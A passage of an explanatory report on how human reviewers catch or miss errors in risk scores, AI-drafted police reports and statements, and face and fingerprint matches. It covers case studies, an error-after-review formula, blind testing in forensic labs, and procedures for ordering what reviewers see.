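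Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail changed few people's behaviour. They estimate that cash bail would stop only about 5% of defendants from offending or missing court. If that is right, judges could have prevented very little even with a perfect score.

A null result from one county may not apply elsewhere. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges with different biases and examined how those biases could shift the estimated effect of the score. The same officials heard cases with and without the PSA, so they may have applied what they learned from it to cases without it, which would make its effect look smaller.

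A newer trial in four Utah counties shows how much local practice matters. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests. The PSA system recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. The published figures imply that, in those cases, judges required cash bail 80% of the time when they had not seen the recommendation and 72% of the time when they had. Utah's judges were therefore much harsher than the recommendations, whereas Wisconsin's officials were mostly more lenient. An agency cannot tell whether its judges are jailing too many people or too few just from knowing that they often override a score.

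It is hard to tell from arrests alone whether the Utah judges' harshness was justified. When judges did not have the PSA but it would have recommended release, 14% of defendants given cash bail were later arrested, compared with 9.8% of those without cash bail. The judges may have identified riskier people, but jail could also have affected the arrest rates. Some defendants given cash bail spent time in jail, where they had less chance of a new arrest, and losing a job while there might have made some of them more likely to offend later.

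### When an override is justified

The best argument for judicial discretion is that a risk score covers only part of what a judge must decide. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that choosing which outcome to predict is already a value judgement. A Virginia judge who spared a 20-year-old from prison might have fully accepted the defendant's risk score as accurate. In the published paper's simulations, strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration but increased young people's sentences, and statistics alone cannot show whether that trade-off is fair.

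A high risk also doesn't mean that detention or bail will help. Imai and colleagues distinguish between people who would not be rearrested either way, people who would be rearrested either way, people whom cash bail would keep from a new arrest, and people whom cash bail would make more likely to be rearrested. A conventional risk score predicts only what happens without cash bail, so it can be the same for people in the last two groups. A judge may have some idea who belongs to which group, although the Dane County estimate suggests that people whom bail would deter are rare.

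Judges may also know facts that the checklist leaves out, such as a job offer that depends on release or a relative who will drive the defendant to court. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they picked out the useful parts of this extra information. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses did not predict pretrial misconduct particularly well.

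Overriding a score also does less harm when the score is a weak predictor. Stevenson and Doleac took random pairs of defendants in which one had reoffended and the other had not. The Virginia score ranked the reoffender as riskier 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A more complex model they built reached only 59.1%. Both figures are low partly because the tool covered only people convicted of fairly similar offences, who are harder to tell apart than a mixed group.

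The main argument against discretion is that it can make decisions inconsistent. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that a simple public formula treats identical cases the same way, while two judges, or one judge on different days, may not. People can also inspect a formula for faults, but they can't directly inspect a judge's reasoning. Restricting overrides may not remove discretion, however. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation. In Virginia, for example, a prosecutor who fills in the worksheet could influence the score before the judge sees it.

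A court can allow overrides and still check them for bias. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) recommend clarifying the override procedure and monitoring its effects. Judges could record which fact justified each override. The court could then check whether that fact predicts missed court dates or new arrests, and whether judges count it equally against Black and White defendants with the same score. A fact that matters for reasons other than prediction, such as a defendant's youth at sentencing, needs a legal justification instead, but the court can still check that judges apply it evenly.

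## What officers and lawyers miss in AI-written documents

An examiner checking a face match has both pictures on the screen, while an officer checking an AI-drafted report has to compare the draft with their memory of the event and, if there is time, a recording. The officer may notice a wrong sentence while reading, but nothing in the draft shows what it leaves out.

### From a recording to a charging memo

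With some report-writing products, officers type in the facts, and with others they answer spoken questions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Another product, Draft One, transcribes body-camera audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. According to the digital rights group EFF, the officer then edits the text and signs an acknowledgement that it is consistent with their recollection. Other programs can then summarise the report or use it to draft a charging memo.

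Each step can lose information. A tool that works only from audio has no record of a bruise or a knife on the counter unless someone mentions it. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested Whisper, a speech recognition program, on body-camera footage. Whisper did well on routine traffic stops but worse in chaotic scenes, where it repeated phrases or missed key details. The language model can then omit or reword parts of the transcript.

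An officer can catch invented details by checking each sentence of the draft against the transcript, but catching omissions requires listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the draft. Neither method reveals words that the software transcribed incorrectly, because the transcript contains the same errors. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) predicts that such errors will mostly go uncorrected, because officers won't remember the whole conversation and replaying it takes too long.

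Calder and colleagues identify 15 policing tasks that language models could do and 17 risks, with 42 examples of how those risks could affect a case. Most of the examples are plausible scenarios rather than recorded errors, so they don't show how often anything goes wrong. Several involve changes that would be hard to detect from the finished document. A model's safety filter may remove a swear word, although the exact words can help to prove an offence. A summary may leave out local slang for a person or a drug. A model may also emphasise different things depending on the subject's gender, though the research that found this looked at care records, not police files.

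### How an added detail reaches a charging decision

Hertfordshire Constabulary tested a tool that once wrote that the weather was clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view. The witness had said neither, according to the error log quoted in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025). Suppose a similar tool drafts the cashier's statement after our robbery. She told the officer that she glimpsed the man's face, and the draft adds that she had a clear view of it. The officer doesn't notice the error. The cashier, still shaken, reads a fluent, otherwise correct page and signs it.

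In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decides on charges in serious cases. The prosecutor must first decide that the usable evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction. A glimpse and a blurred still might not meet that test. With the added sentence, the prosecutor appears to have a good eyewitness as well as a face match. The charging memo can repeat the sentence accurately, so comparing the memo with the statement won't expose the error. The defence lawyer reads the same statement and may advise the suspect to plead guilty.

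The same sentence could also damage a sound case. If the cashier tells the court that a shelf was in the way, the defence can use her signed statement to attack her credibility. Correcting the draft before she signs doesn't entirely remove this risk. Calder and colleagues say the faulty version should go on the schedule of unused material, and the defence could use it to suggest that she changed her story.

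### The Hertfordshire witness statements

Hertfordshire's tool, ADA, transcribed video interviews with victims of domestic abuse, then drafted a statement in two or three minutes. An officer checked the statement and the victim signed it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird evaluated the first version of ADA while the pilot was paused. They interviewed staff, including three officers who had used the tool, and compared 14 AI-written statements with eight written by people.

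The AI statements had less than half as many grammatical errors, but they were harder to read and more like academic prose. Officers noticed words victims were unlikely to have used, such as "insidious". They also reported that ADA often left out information, jumbled the order of events and introduced people who had nothing to do with the offence.

The differences could affect a prosecutor's view of a case. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird give disguised extracts from two statements based on the same interview:

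| Subject | Officer's version | ADA's version |
|---|---|---|
| The assault | He put his hands around her neck but did not squeeze | He attempted to strangle her |
| What provoked him | She refused to give him more money | She had locked her phone |
| Her emergency call on another day | He knocked the phone out of her hand | He took the phone and disconnected the call |
| Date of the assault | Sunday 18 February 2024 | "A Sunday morning" |

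ADA's account of the assault sounds more serious, but it also notes that she did not struggle to breathe. Without the recording, nobody can tell from the extracts which version of the phone incident is right, and the officer may have made the mistake.

One officer was confident that a final statement would never misrepresent the witness, because the officer and the witness both read it and it "almost goes through two checks". The evaluation did not test this. An error log contains only the errors that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how many were missed. The two checks are also not independent, because both people read the same draft. A missing detail could get past both of them, since the witness may not know that it matters in law and the officer, who was not there, may not know that it happened.

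ADA added an estimated 18.5 minutes of work per incident. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird suggest that the longer calls may reflect greater care, but they also found that checking offset much of the time saved by faster drafting. Hertfordshire has since stopped using the tool, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries*. Other forces in England and Wales began using commercial AI tools to turn officers' interviews into court statements. VinciWorks' *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements* reports that a national body, Police.AI, told some of them to stop until they had completed proper assessments.

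### What studies of Draft One measured

*No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial, found that Draft One did not save officers a significant amount of time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion after three months and stopped using the tool. According to EFF, their deputy chief told reporters that reviewing the drafts reduced the time saved by generating them. Agencies that buy such a tool to save time therefore risk weaker review, because the easiest way for officers to work faster with it is to check the drafts less.

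Other studies measured the quality of the reports. Axon had 24 outside experts rate reports without knowing which ones were written with Draft One. According to a summary quoted by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, the AI-assisted reports had better terminology and coherence and were about as complete, neutral and objective as the others. Axon sells Draft One, so an independent test is stronger evidence.

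Adams and colleagues (2026) studied 92 police supervisors who had spent an average of almost 22 years approving reports. The supervisors made 354 assessments of 80 reports. Officers had written 20 of those reports with the AI tool Draft One, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes such tools. The supervisors could not tell which reports involved AI. They rated the AI reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but they approved about 22% of reports in each group.

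The ACLU takes the accuracy ratings as a sign that polished writing does not fool experienced managers. Adams and colleagues are less reassured, because the supervisors also rated the AI reports as less complete but approved them just as often. Approval matters more in practice than the ratings, since it determines whether a report goes back to the officer for correction.

Neither finding is very firm. The supervisors rated six qualities, and if the ratings were independent, chance would produce at least one difference as strong as the one for accuracy about one time in five. All six ratings were lower for the AI reports, but the same people gave them after reading the same documents, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence. If the assessments were spread evenly, only about 90 concerned AI reports, and the experiment could have missed a difference in approval rates of up to about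 10 percentage points. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seems, not how many errors it contains.

None of these evaluations provides a miss rate for officers or supervisors. To measure one, researchers would need to plant known errors in drafts, including omissions, and count how many the reviewers caught. They would also need some correct drafts to measure the wrong-overturn rate. The planted errors should be plausible. According to Above the Law, Draft One picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background at one police department and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. The department noticed that error, but this is weak evidence that it would notice an invented time of day.

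### An invented football match in Birmingham

An AI error can get past several people even when it is easy to check. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a body convened by the city council, on a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group decided that Maccabi's fans should not attend. The force's later written report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but this claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and no such match had taken place.

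A police commander prepared the report, and the force's most senior leaders approved it. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that some of the material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit and that the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The review therefore failed partly because people approved a false claim, but also because the force skipped a check that might have caught it.

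The report then went to the Safety Advisory Group, which wanted it to help reconsider the ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) criticises the group for not challenging the force's evidence enough. The error also went uncorrected during direct questioning in Parliament. In December, the chief constable told the committee that the match had come from "social media scraping". In January, he said it had come from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. By then, others in the force knew about Copilot, and he corrected his evidence a few days later.

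The advisory group decided on the original ban eight days before it received the report, so the invented match did not cause that decision. However, the committee found that a police letter sent before the ban also contained questionable claims, some from an AI search, about disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. The report also contained an error that did not come from AI, the claim that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. The chief constable later called that figure a "professional assumption".

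The invented match is not an example of contextual bias, but human bias may help explain why nobody questioned it. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, had influenced the force's assessment of Maccabi's fans. In August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff.

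### Whether the draft changes the officer's memory

Anyone could have looked up the West Ham match, but often the only check on a police report is the officer's memory. That check works only if reading the draft has not changed the memory. People who encounter false information after an event may later recall it as part of the event. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, and it is among the most robust findings in their field, as Milne and a co-author explain in *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*

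Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether false information in AI-written reports affects readers' memory and perception of an incident in *Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception*. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they gave them an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false information, and then tested their memory. The false information impaired readers' memory and influenced their view of the incident, especially among those who identified strongly with the police.

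Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage. They call these "largely effective" in the paper's abstract but describe the protection as "partial" in their conference summary. Either way, an officer who actively looks for errors is probably safer than one who only reads the draft through.

The participants had only read about the incident, and the effect of a flawed draft on an officer's memory of an event they lived through remains untested. The effect could be weaker, because taking part in an event may leave a stronger memory than reading a summary. But officers may confuse similar incidents from the same shift, and they may trust a draft more because it is based on a recording.

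Officers' unaided memories are not a reliable standard for checking a draft. In *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues had 11 officers take part in staged scenarios and write a report on one of them from memory. The reports averaged 2.6 minor and 5.4 moderate errors, not counting any serious ones. A draft based on a recording could correct some false memories while creating others. The officer may then repeat a false detail in court and sincerely believe it, which would make it harder to expose in cross-examination.

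## Calculating how much error a review stage removes

Reviewers correct some of a model's errors, but they also overturn some of its correct outputs, so an office can end up with more errors than if nobody had checked. Three rates determine the result. Write e for the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, m for the reviewers' miss rate and w for their wrong-overturn rate:

error rate after review = e × m + (1 − e) × w

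The first term covers the model errors that reviewers accept, and the second covers the correct outputs that they reject. Review lowers the error rate only if reviewers remove more errors than they add:

e × (1 − m) > (1 − e) × w

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the phone records fit a suspect's alibi, and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers miss half of its errors and overturn 3% of its correct answers. They therefore leave 25 of the 50 wrong answers in place and overturn about 28 of the 950 correct ones. The office ends up with about 53 wrong answers, three more than the model produced. If the reviewers missed only 20% of the errors, 10 would remain and the total would fall to about 38.

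The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong answer leads to the right one. That holds for yes-or-no questions, but a reviewer working from a candidate list can reject one wrong face and then pick another, which counts as a miss.

As a model improves, its reviewers can afford fewer wrong overturns. This table gives the wrong-overturn rate at which review stops reducing the number of errors:

| Model's error rate | Limit if reviewers miss 50% of errors | Limit if they miss 20% |
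|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The best face-matching system that Carragher and Hancock tested made so few errors that even a reviewer who caught them all would add more errors than they removed if they overturned more than about 2% of its correct labels. Participants overturned at least 14%. Review did help with the worst system, cutting its error rate from 45% to about 25%.

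### Weighing the two kinds of error

The formula weights all errors equally. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are all reported face matches, and the agency considers a false match ten times as bad as a lost lead. Without review, the 50 false matches are as bad as 500 lost leads. With review, the 25 false matches and 28 lost leads are together as bad as 278 lost leads. Review is then worthwhile even though it raises the total number of errors from 50 to 53.

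For 1,000 reports of "no match", the same rates give the opposite result. The model's 50 errors are lost leads, for a weighted error total of 50. Reviewers recover 25 of those leads but turn 28 correct reports into false matches, which raises the total to 305. An agency therefore needs separate miss and wrong-overturn rates for each kind of output. It also needs to know what happens after a rejection, because a wrong overturn that only triggers a second look takes some time but may do no other harm.

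### Why a second reviewer may add little

If two reviewers each miss half of a model's errors, and their misses are independent, a quarter of the errors remain. In general, the result depends on how many of the errors missed by the first reviewer are also missed by the second. A second reviewer who sees the first verdict may miss nearly all of them.

Reviewers can also miss the same errors without seeing each other's work. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 50 fit the detective's theory of the case and 50 do not. The theory shaped the prompt, and both reviewers have heard it. Each reviewer misses 90% of the errors that fit the theory and 10% of the others, or half of all the errors. If their misses are independent within each group, about 41 errors get past both reviewers, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates would give 25.

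*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a European study of casework by firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases. The odds that two examiners disagreed were five times as high when the second did not know the first one's conclusion. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher status. Nobody knew the right answers in those cases, so the study can't show how many of the extra disagreements caught an error. Blind checking may not remove the influence of status, because higher-status examiners have a large influence on the discussion that follows, according to a Forensic Resources summary of research on such checks.

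In a Rhode Island case that came to light in 2024, three examiners concluded that a gun had fired a cartridge case, although basic features of the marks ruled that gun out. Scientific American attributes the error to a search for confirming details, compounded by non-blind verification. The conclusion would have looked very strong if the three opinions had been counted as independent.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory that mainly serves the city's police, has used both blind and non-blind verification. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that eight of 40 blind verifications of firearms evidence led to a consultation because the examiners had reached different conclusions. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports only one documented consultation over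 differing conclusions in a separate set of 51 test cases, where the second examiner could normally see the first result. The comparison is rough because the evidence differed and the laboratory's policy on consultations dates only from 2018.

A second examiner who works blind will still repeat some of the first examiner's errors. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that a second examiner working independently would disagree with 81% of false negatives, where the first examiner had excluded prints from the same finger, and repeat the other 19%. The examiners' average false negative rate was 8.8%, so the second examiner would have repeated only about 9% if their errors had been independent. The estimate is higher because some prints are hard for everyone. A new examiner was still a better check than the original one, who repeated about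 30% of these errors months later.

The same problem affects a model and its first reviewer. In Carragher and Hancock's data, face pairs that were difficult for the software also tended to be difficult for people, especially when both pictures showed the same person. A reviewer who gets 75% of ordinary pairs right will therefore probably miss more than 25% of the software's errors. The miss rate in the formula has to come from errors like those the model makes.

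### Override rates, time spent and signatures

Agencies often have records of how many outputs their reviewers changed. The override rate combines good and bad corrections, so it can't show whether review is working. These three invented reviewers check the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and each overrides 53:

| Reviewer | Model errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left |
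|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 8 | 13 |
| B | 25 | 28 | 53 |
| C | 5 | 48 | 93 |

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 2% over a year, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking its output.

Review time can show that a report wasn't checked, because an officer who approves four pages after ten seconds hasn't read them. But a long review may still be poor, as when fingerprint examiners spent extra time on whichever print came first in a list, even though the order was random.

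We can learn even less about how much error review removes from an officer's signed confirmation. In July 2025, EFF reported that the logs of Axon's Draft One recorded when an officer generated a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but that the product kept neither the first draft nor later versions, so nobody can count how many errors the officer corrected. An Axon manager said the company wanted to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Axon also told one police department that, on at least three occasions, a bug had let officers bypass the features meant to deter them from submitting unread reports.

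Some agencies could not identify which reports to check. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list their Draft One reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 because it required a disclosure line in each report and could search for it.

### Planted errors, innocent faces and blind rechecks

An agency can measure a miss rate directly by giving reviewers outputs that it knows are wrong. Axon's Draft One has an optional setting that inserts absurd sentences into drafts, such as one about a flying squirrel, but this would test only whether the officer had read the draft. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) reports that Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies said they wouldn't use the setting.

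Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used more realistic errors, asking experienced officers to correct reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. The Federation of American Scientists memo on the exercise gives no miss rate and cautions that the officers had no training in editing AI text and were not doing their normal work.

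For face searches, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* suggests adding people to the candidate list who cannot be the culprit, such as similar-looking people who had died before the crime. Suppose each list has ten faces, two of them known to be innocent, and reviewers pick one of those two in 4% of searches. If the other innocent faces are equally likely to be picked, reviewers pick one of those in about 14% of searches when the culprit is on the list and 16% when the culprit is not. That estimate will be too low if the added faces resemble the probe image less than the software's own candidates do, which is likely if they come from a much smaller database.

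Planted errors cover only the mistakes a tester thought of. To find others, an office can have somebody recheck a random sample of real outputs without knowing the first result. The sample must include outputs that reviewers accepted, because those contain the errors they missed. Police in Boulder, Colorado, have tried a monthly audit that compares AI-generated reports with the video. This comparison can also reveal omissions.

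Two blind checks of the same sample can also give an estimate of the errors that both missed, but the estimate depends heavily on the checks being independent. In the example of the detective's theory, each reviewer finds 50 errors, and 41 of these are on both lists, so the first reviewer has found 82% of the second one's errors. If the first reviewer had also found 82% of all errors, there would be 61 in total. The two have found 59 between them, so only about two would remain, but 41 actually do. An office can avoid this underestimate by planting errors that fit the prevailing theory.

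### How many tests, and how realistic

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors that reviewers miss. If a reviewer misses four of 20 planted errors, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. With 20 misses out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 13% to 29%. An office that reviews 200 memos a month and adds ten with planted errors each month would need ten months to reach 100, and would then know the miss rate only for the office as a whole, not for each reviewer.

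Estimating the wrong-overturn rate takes an even larger sample, because small differences in it matter more. If reviewers overturn 15 of 500 correct outputs, the measured rate is 3%, with a plausible range of about 1.8% to 4.9%. In the first example, review reduced the number of errors only if this rate was below 2.6%. The plausible range includes 2.6%, so even 500 correct outputs would not be enough to show whether review helped.

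Reviewers should not be able to tell which cases are tests. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors, in both directions, on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests. Examiners who know they are being tested can also resort to guessing. Scurich and Albright describe a 2023 bullet comparison test in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the gun in question. Excluding one easy bullet, 19% of the answers were false matches, partly because some examiners assumed that at least one bullet had to match. Tests from the company that produced this one usually have error rates of 1% or less, but its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

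Disguising a test takes work. Houston analysts recognised some tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, and another because a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charged them a dollar for a false alarm, then used their reasons for suspecting a test to improve the next ones. It also had case managers between the police and the analysts, which *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes as necessary for blind testing. An analyst who deals directly with the detective could easily discover that a case isn't real.

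The most realistic errors for AI output are ones the model has already made. An office shouldn't collect them only from its reviewers' corrections, because those include only errors that people can catch. Comparing drafts with recordings will also supply some that reviewers missed.

Testers should keep planted errors out of live cases. If an officer misses an invented knife in a real report, the false detail may reach the prosecutor. Software could delete the sentence before filing, but reading it could already have altered the officer's memory of the incident. Using a staged incident with invented names, or a copy of a closed file, avoids both problems. Houston takes similar precautions. It searches its test fingerprints under fictitious names and only in the local database, and it keeps its test DNA profiles out of the national database. It also warns the officer whose name appears on a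 test request, in case an analyst calls with questions.

### What Houston's blind tests found

From September 2015 to the end of 2018, Houston's quality staff submitted 973 test samples in fields including toxicology, fingerprints, firearms and DNA. Analysts completed 901 of them in that period, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. A satisfactory result did not always mean the laboratory had found the right answer. If a database search failed to return the person who had left a fingerprint, the examiner could pass by correctly rejecting every candidate.

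CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) summarises a later analysis of 376 test prints from 144 cases. Of Houston's tests, this one most resembles a review of AI output, because examiners judged candidates that a program had selected. They never identified the wrong person, and rejected the right one only twice when the search had returned him. But they reported no match for 41% of the prints, and the source was always in the database.

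| Print quality | Correct | No match reported | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Middling | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
| Poor | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

The figures imply that examiners saw only wrong candidates for about 150 prints and rejected them all. That is a strong result, though with 150 prints the true rate of false identifications could still be as high as 2%. But even a careful reviewer cannot choose a person who isn't on the list, so the miss rate for that kind of error is 100% unless somebody runs another search. An agency that tested only its examiners would have recorded two errors and overlooked about 150 failed searches.

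The error rate in the firearms results depends heavily on how inconclusive answers are scored. In the 51 test cases, examiners never matched items from different guns or excluded items from the same gun. But they called 40% of all comparisons inconclusive, including 74% of those between different guns. Neuman and colleagues regard this as acceptable because the laboratory deliberately submitted difficult items and its standards allow inconclusive answers. If only correct conclusions count as successes, the examiners failed in 40% of comparisons.

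A prosecutor's office faces the same choice when a reviewer sends a memo back for more work instead of approving or rejecting it. The office should decide before the test how to score these returns. Returning a wrong memo stops the error for the time being, so it can reasonably count as a catch. Returns of correct memos should be counted separately, as delays.

Houston aims for test cases equal to about 5% of each section's monthly output. The supplies cost little in most fields, but toxicology's cost almost $29,000 in 2018 because the laboratory buys blood samples with known alcohol levels. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. An office testing the review of AI-written memos would still need someone to write believable case files and keep them separate from real ones.

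## Controlling what reviewers and models see, and when

Planted errors and blind rechecks measure how many mistakes reviewers miss. To lower that number, an agency can control what reviewers and models see, and in what order. An FBI mistake from 2004 shows why this might help. A database search returned Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer from Oregon, as a possible source of a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. Senior FBI examiners wrongly declared a match with "100%" certainty.

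*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) identifies several possible sources of bias in the Mayfield case. The examiners had the computer's similarity rankings. They studied Mayfield's print alongside the crime-scene print instead of first analysing the crime-scene print alone. They knew he was on an FBI watch list, and the examiners who verified the match knew a colleague had already declared it. An official review concluded that confirmation bias played a role, though nobody can say how much each source contributed.

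### Rating and ordering the information

Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E) is a procedure that withholds irrelevant information, and delays and documents relevant information that may bias. Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka proposed it in 2021. It extends an earlier method, designed for comparing fingerprints, bullets and handwriting, to any expert judgement. The steps are:

1. List each item of information and rate it for relevance (how central it is to the task), objectivity (how little room it leaves for interpretation) and biasing power (how strongly it pushes towards one conclusion).
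2. Remove the irrelevant items and order the rest, starting with the most relevant, most objective and least biasing.
3. Examine the first item and record a judgement.
4. Reveal the next item.
5. Log any change to the judgement, with the reason, and repeat until no items remain.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the first step into a worksheet with three scales from 1 to 5. The worksheet measures subjectivity and irrelevance, instead of objectivity and relevance, so that a high score is bad on every scale. A laboratory can set a cut-off and never show the examiner an item that scores above it, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues don't specify one.

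They suggest ratings for many kinds of information, based on published experiments, but some of the ratings rest on little evidence. Their suggested rating for the biasing power of a verified alibi is 4 out of 5, and the only study they cite for it is Dror and Charlton's experiment with six fingerprint experts.

### One face search from start to finish

The table gives the suggested ratings for fingerprint work and applies them to the face search in our robbery.

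| Item | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the face examiner sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe image | 1 | 3, or 5 if it is poor | 1 | First, alone |
| Candidate images | 4 | 4 | 1 | Second, in random order |
| Ranks and scores | 4 | 4 | 3 | Third |
| Suspect's past conviction | 4 | 4 | 5 | Never |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 | Never |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | Never |

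A case manager removes the conviction and any theory about the culprit from the detective's request, then passes on the still with details such as the camera angle. The examiner studies only the still and writes down which features are clear enough to compare and whether the picture is good enough to search. This record makes it harder to reinterpret the still later to fit a mugshot. Once an examiner has seen a sharp mugshot of a man with a scar, a smudge on the still can start to look like a scar.

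A colleague runs the search, removes the names, ranks and scores, and shuffles the candidates. The examiner sees each face with the date of the photograph, compares them all with the still, and records a choice (or "none of them") and a level of confidence. The examiner sees the ranks and scores only after recording these. If the examiner has chosen a man whom the software ranked ninth, with a score barely above the threshold, the examiner may withdraw the match, but the log will contain both decisions and the reason for the change.

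A second examiner repeats the same steps without knowing the first result. The detective then receives both conclusions and the log, and is the first person to weigh the face match together with the conviction. The defence can also use the log in court to check what each examiner knew when they made each decision.

### What each change costs

Researchers have tried two of these changes with face recognition output: hiding the scores and having the person judge first. Shuffling, blind verification and case managers come from fingerprint and other forensic work.

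Hiding scores takes almost no time, but reviewers then can't see when the system was close to giving the other answer. Revealing the scores after reviewers make their first judgement gives them that information, but can still sway them. In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe the Dutch national police's system, which hides candidates' names from fingerprint examiners but still shows the scores. The force was considering hiding the scores and shuffling the candidate list, which Gibb and Riemen say needs more research.

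Shuffling the candidate list takes examiners more time. Suppose a system puts 95% of the matches it finds in first place on a list of 20. An examiner who works down the list and stops at the match makes about 1.5 comparisons on average, or 10.5 if the list is shuffled. Some of that extra work is useful, because examiners may otherwise pay less attention to lower candidates or skip them, as Gibb and Riemen warn. Shuffling adds no comparisons for an examiner who compares every face, as LSU-E would require.

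Judging before seeing the AI output gives only partial protection, as Ng's experiment showed. Because everyone in the experiment judged first, it can't show how many more wrong labels people would have accepted if they had seen the labels first. But the first judgement is still useful even if the person later changes it, because an agency can compare it with the AI's answer or combine the two, as Phillips and colleagues did.

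Reviewing the evidence before seeing the AI's output takes longer when that output is a document. A prosecutor who reads the whole file before opening an AI-drafted charging memo saves writing time but no reading time. A quicker option, so far untested, would be to answer two or three specific questions before opening the memo, such as whether the search was lawful. An officer could likewise note the main facts of an incident before opening a drafted report, which would leave a record unaffected by the draft.

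Blind verification needs more staff, and it is easy to do badly. In the Dutch system, two more examiners check each proposed match. Neither can see the other's work, and each must analyse the crime-scene mark before seeing the suspect's print. But only proposed matches reach this stage, so both can guess what the first examiner concluded. Mixing in some rejected pairs would hide that conclusion but require more comparisons. If the two disagree, three others may examine the mark and discuss it, and the most cautious opinion prevails if they can't agree. A difficult mark can occupy eight people. Gibb and Riemen offer the system as a benchmark for other forces, but Riemen manages it, and a description of good practice is weaker evidence than a measured fall in errors.

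A case manager costs a salary and may withhold something the examiner needs. Examiners can't easily do the filtering themselves, because they have to read an item to find out that it is irrelevant, and by then it may have influenced them. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors despite instructions to ignore it. A small agency could copy two cheaper Dutch rules: only the examiner who decides how much effort a mark deserves knows the case, and nobody examines marks from their own region.

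Detectives and prosecutors need all the information in a case, but they can still control the order in which they learn it. *Biased and Biasing* recommends that they watch camera footage before reading eyewitness testimony. By the same reasoning, they should watch the footage before reading an AI summary of it. Controlling the order is harder at a crime scene, where investigators gather evidence and interpret it at the same time. According to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, it remains unclear how they could use LSU-E there.

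### Redacting race before a charging decision

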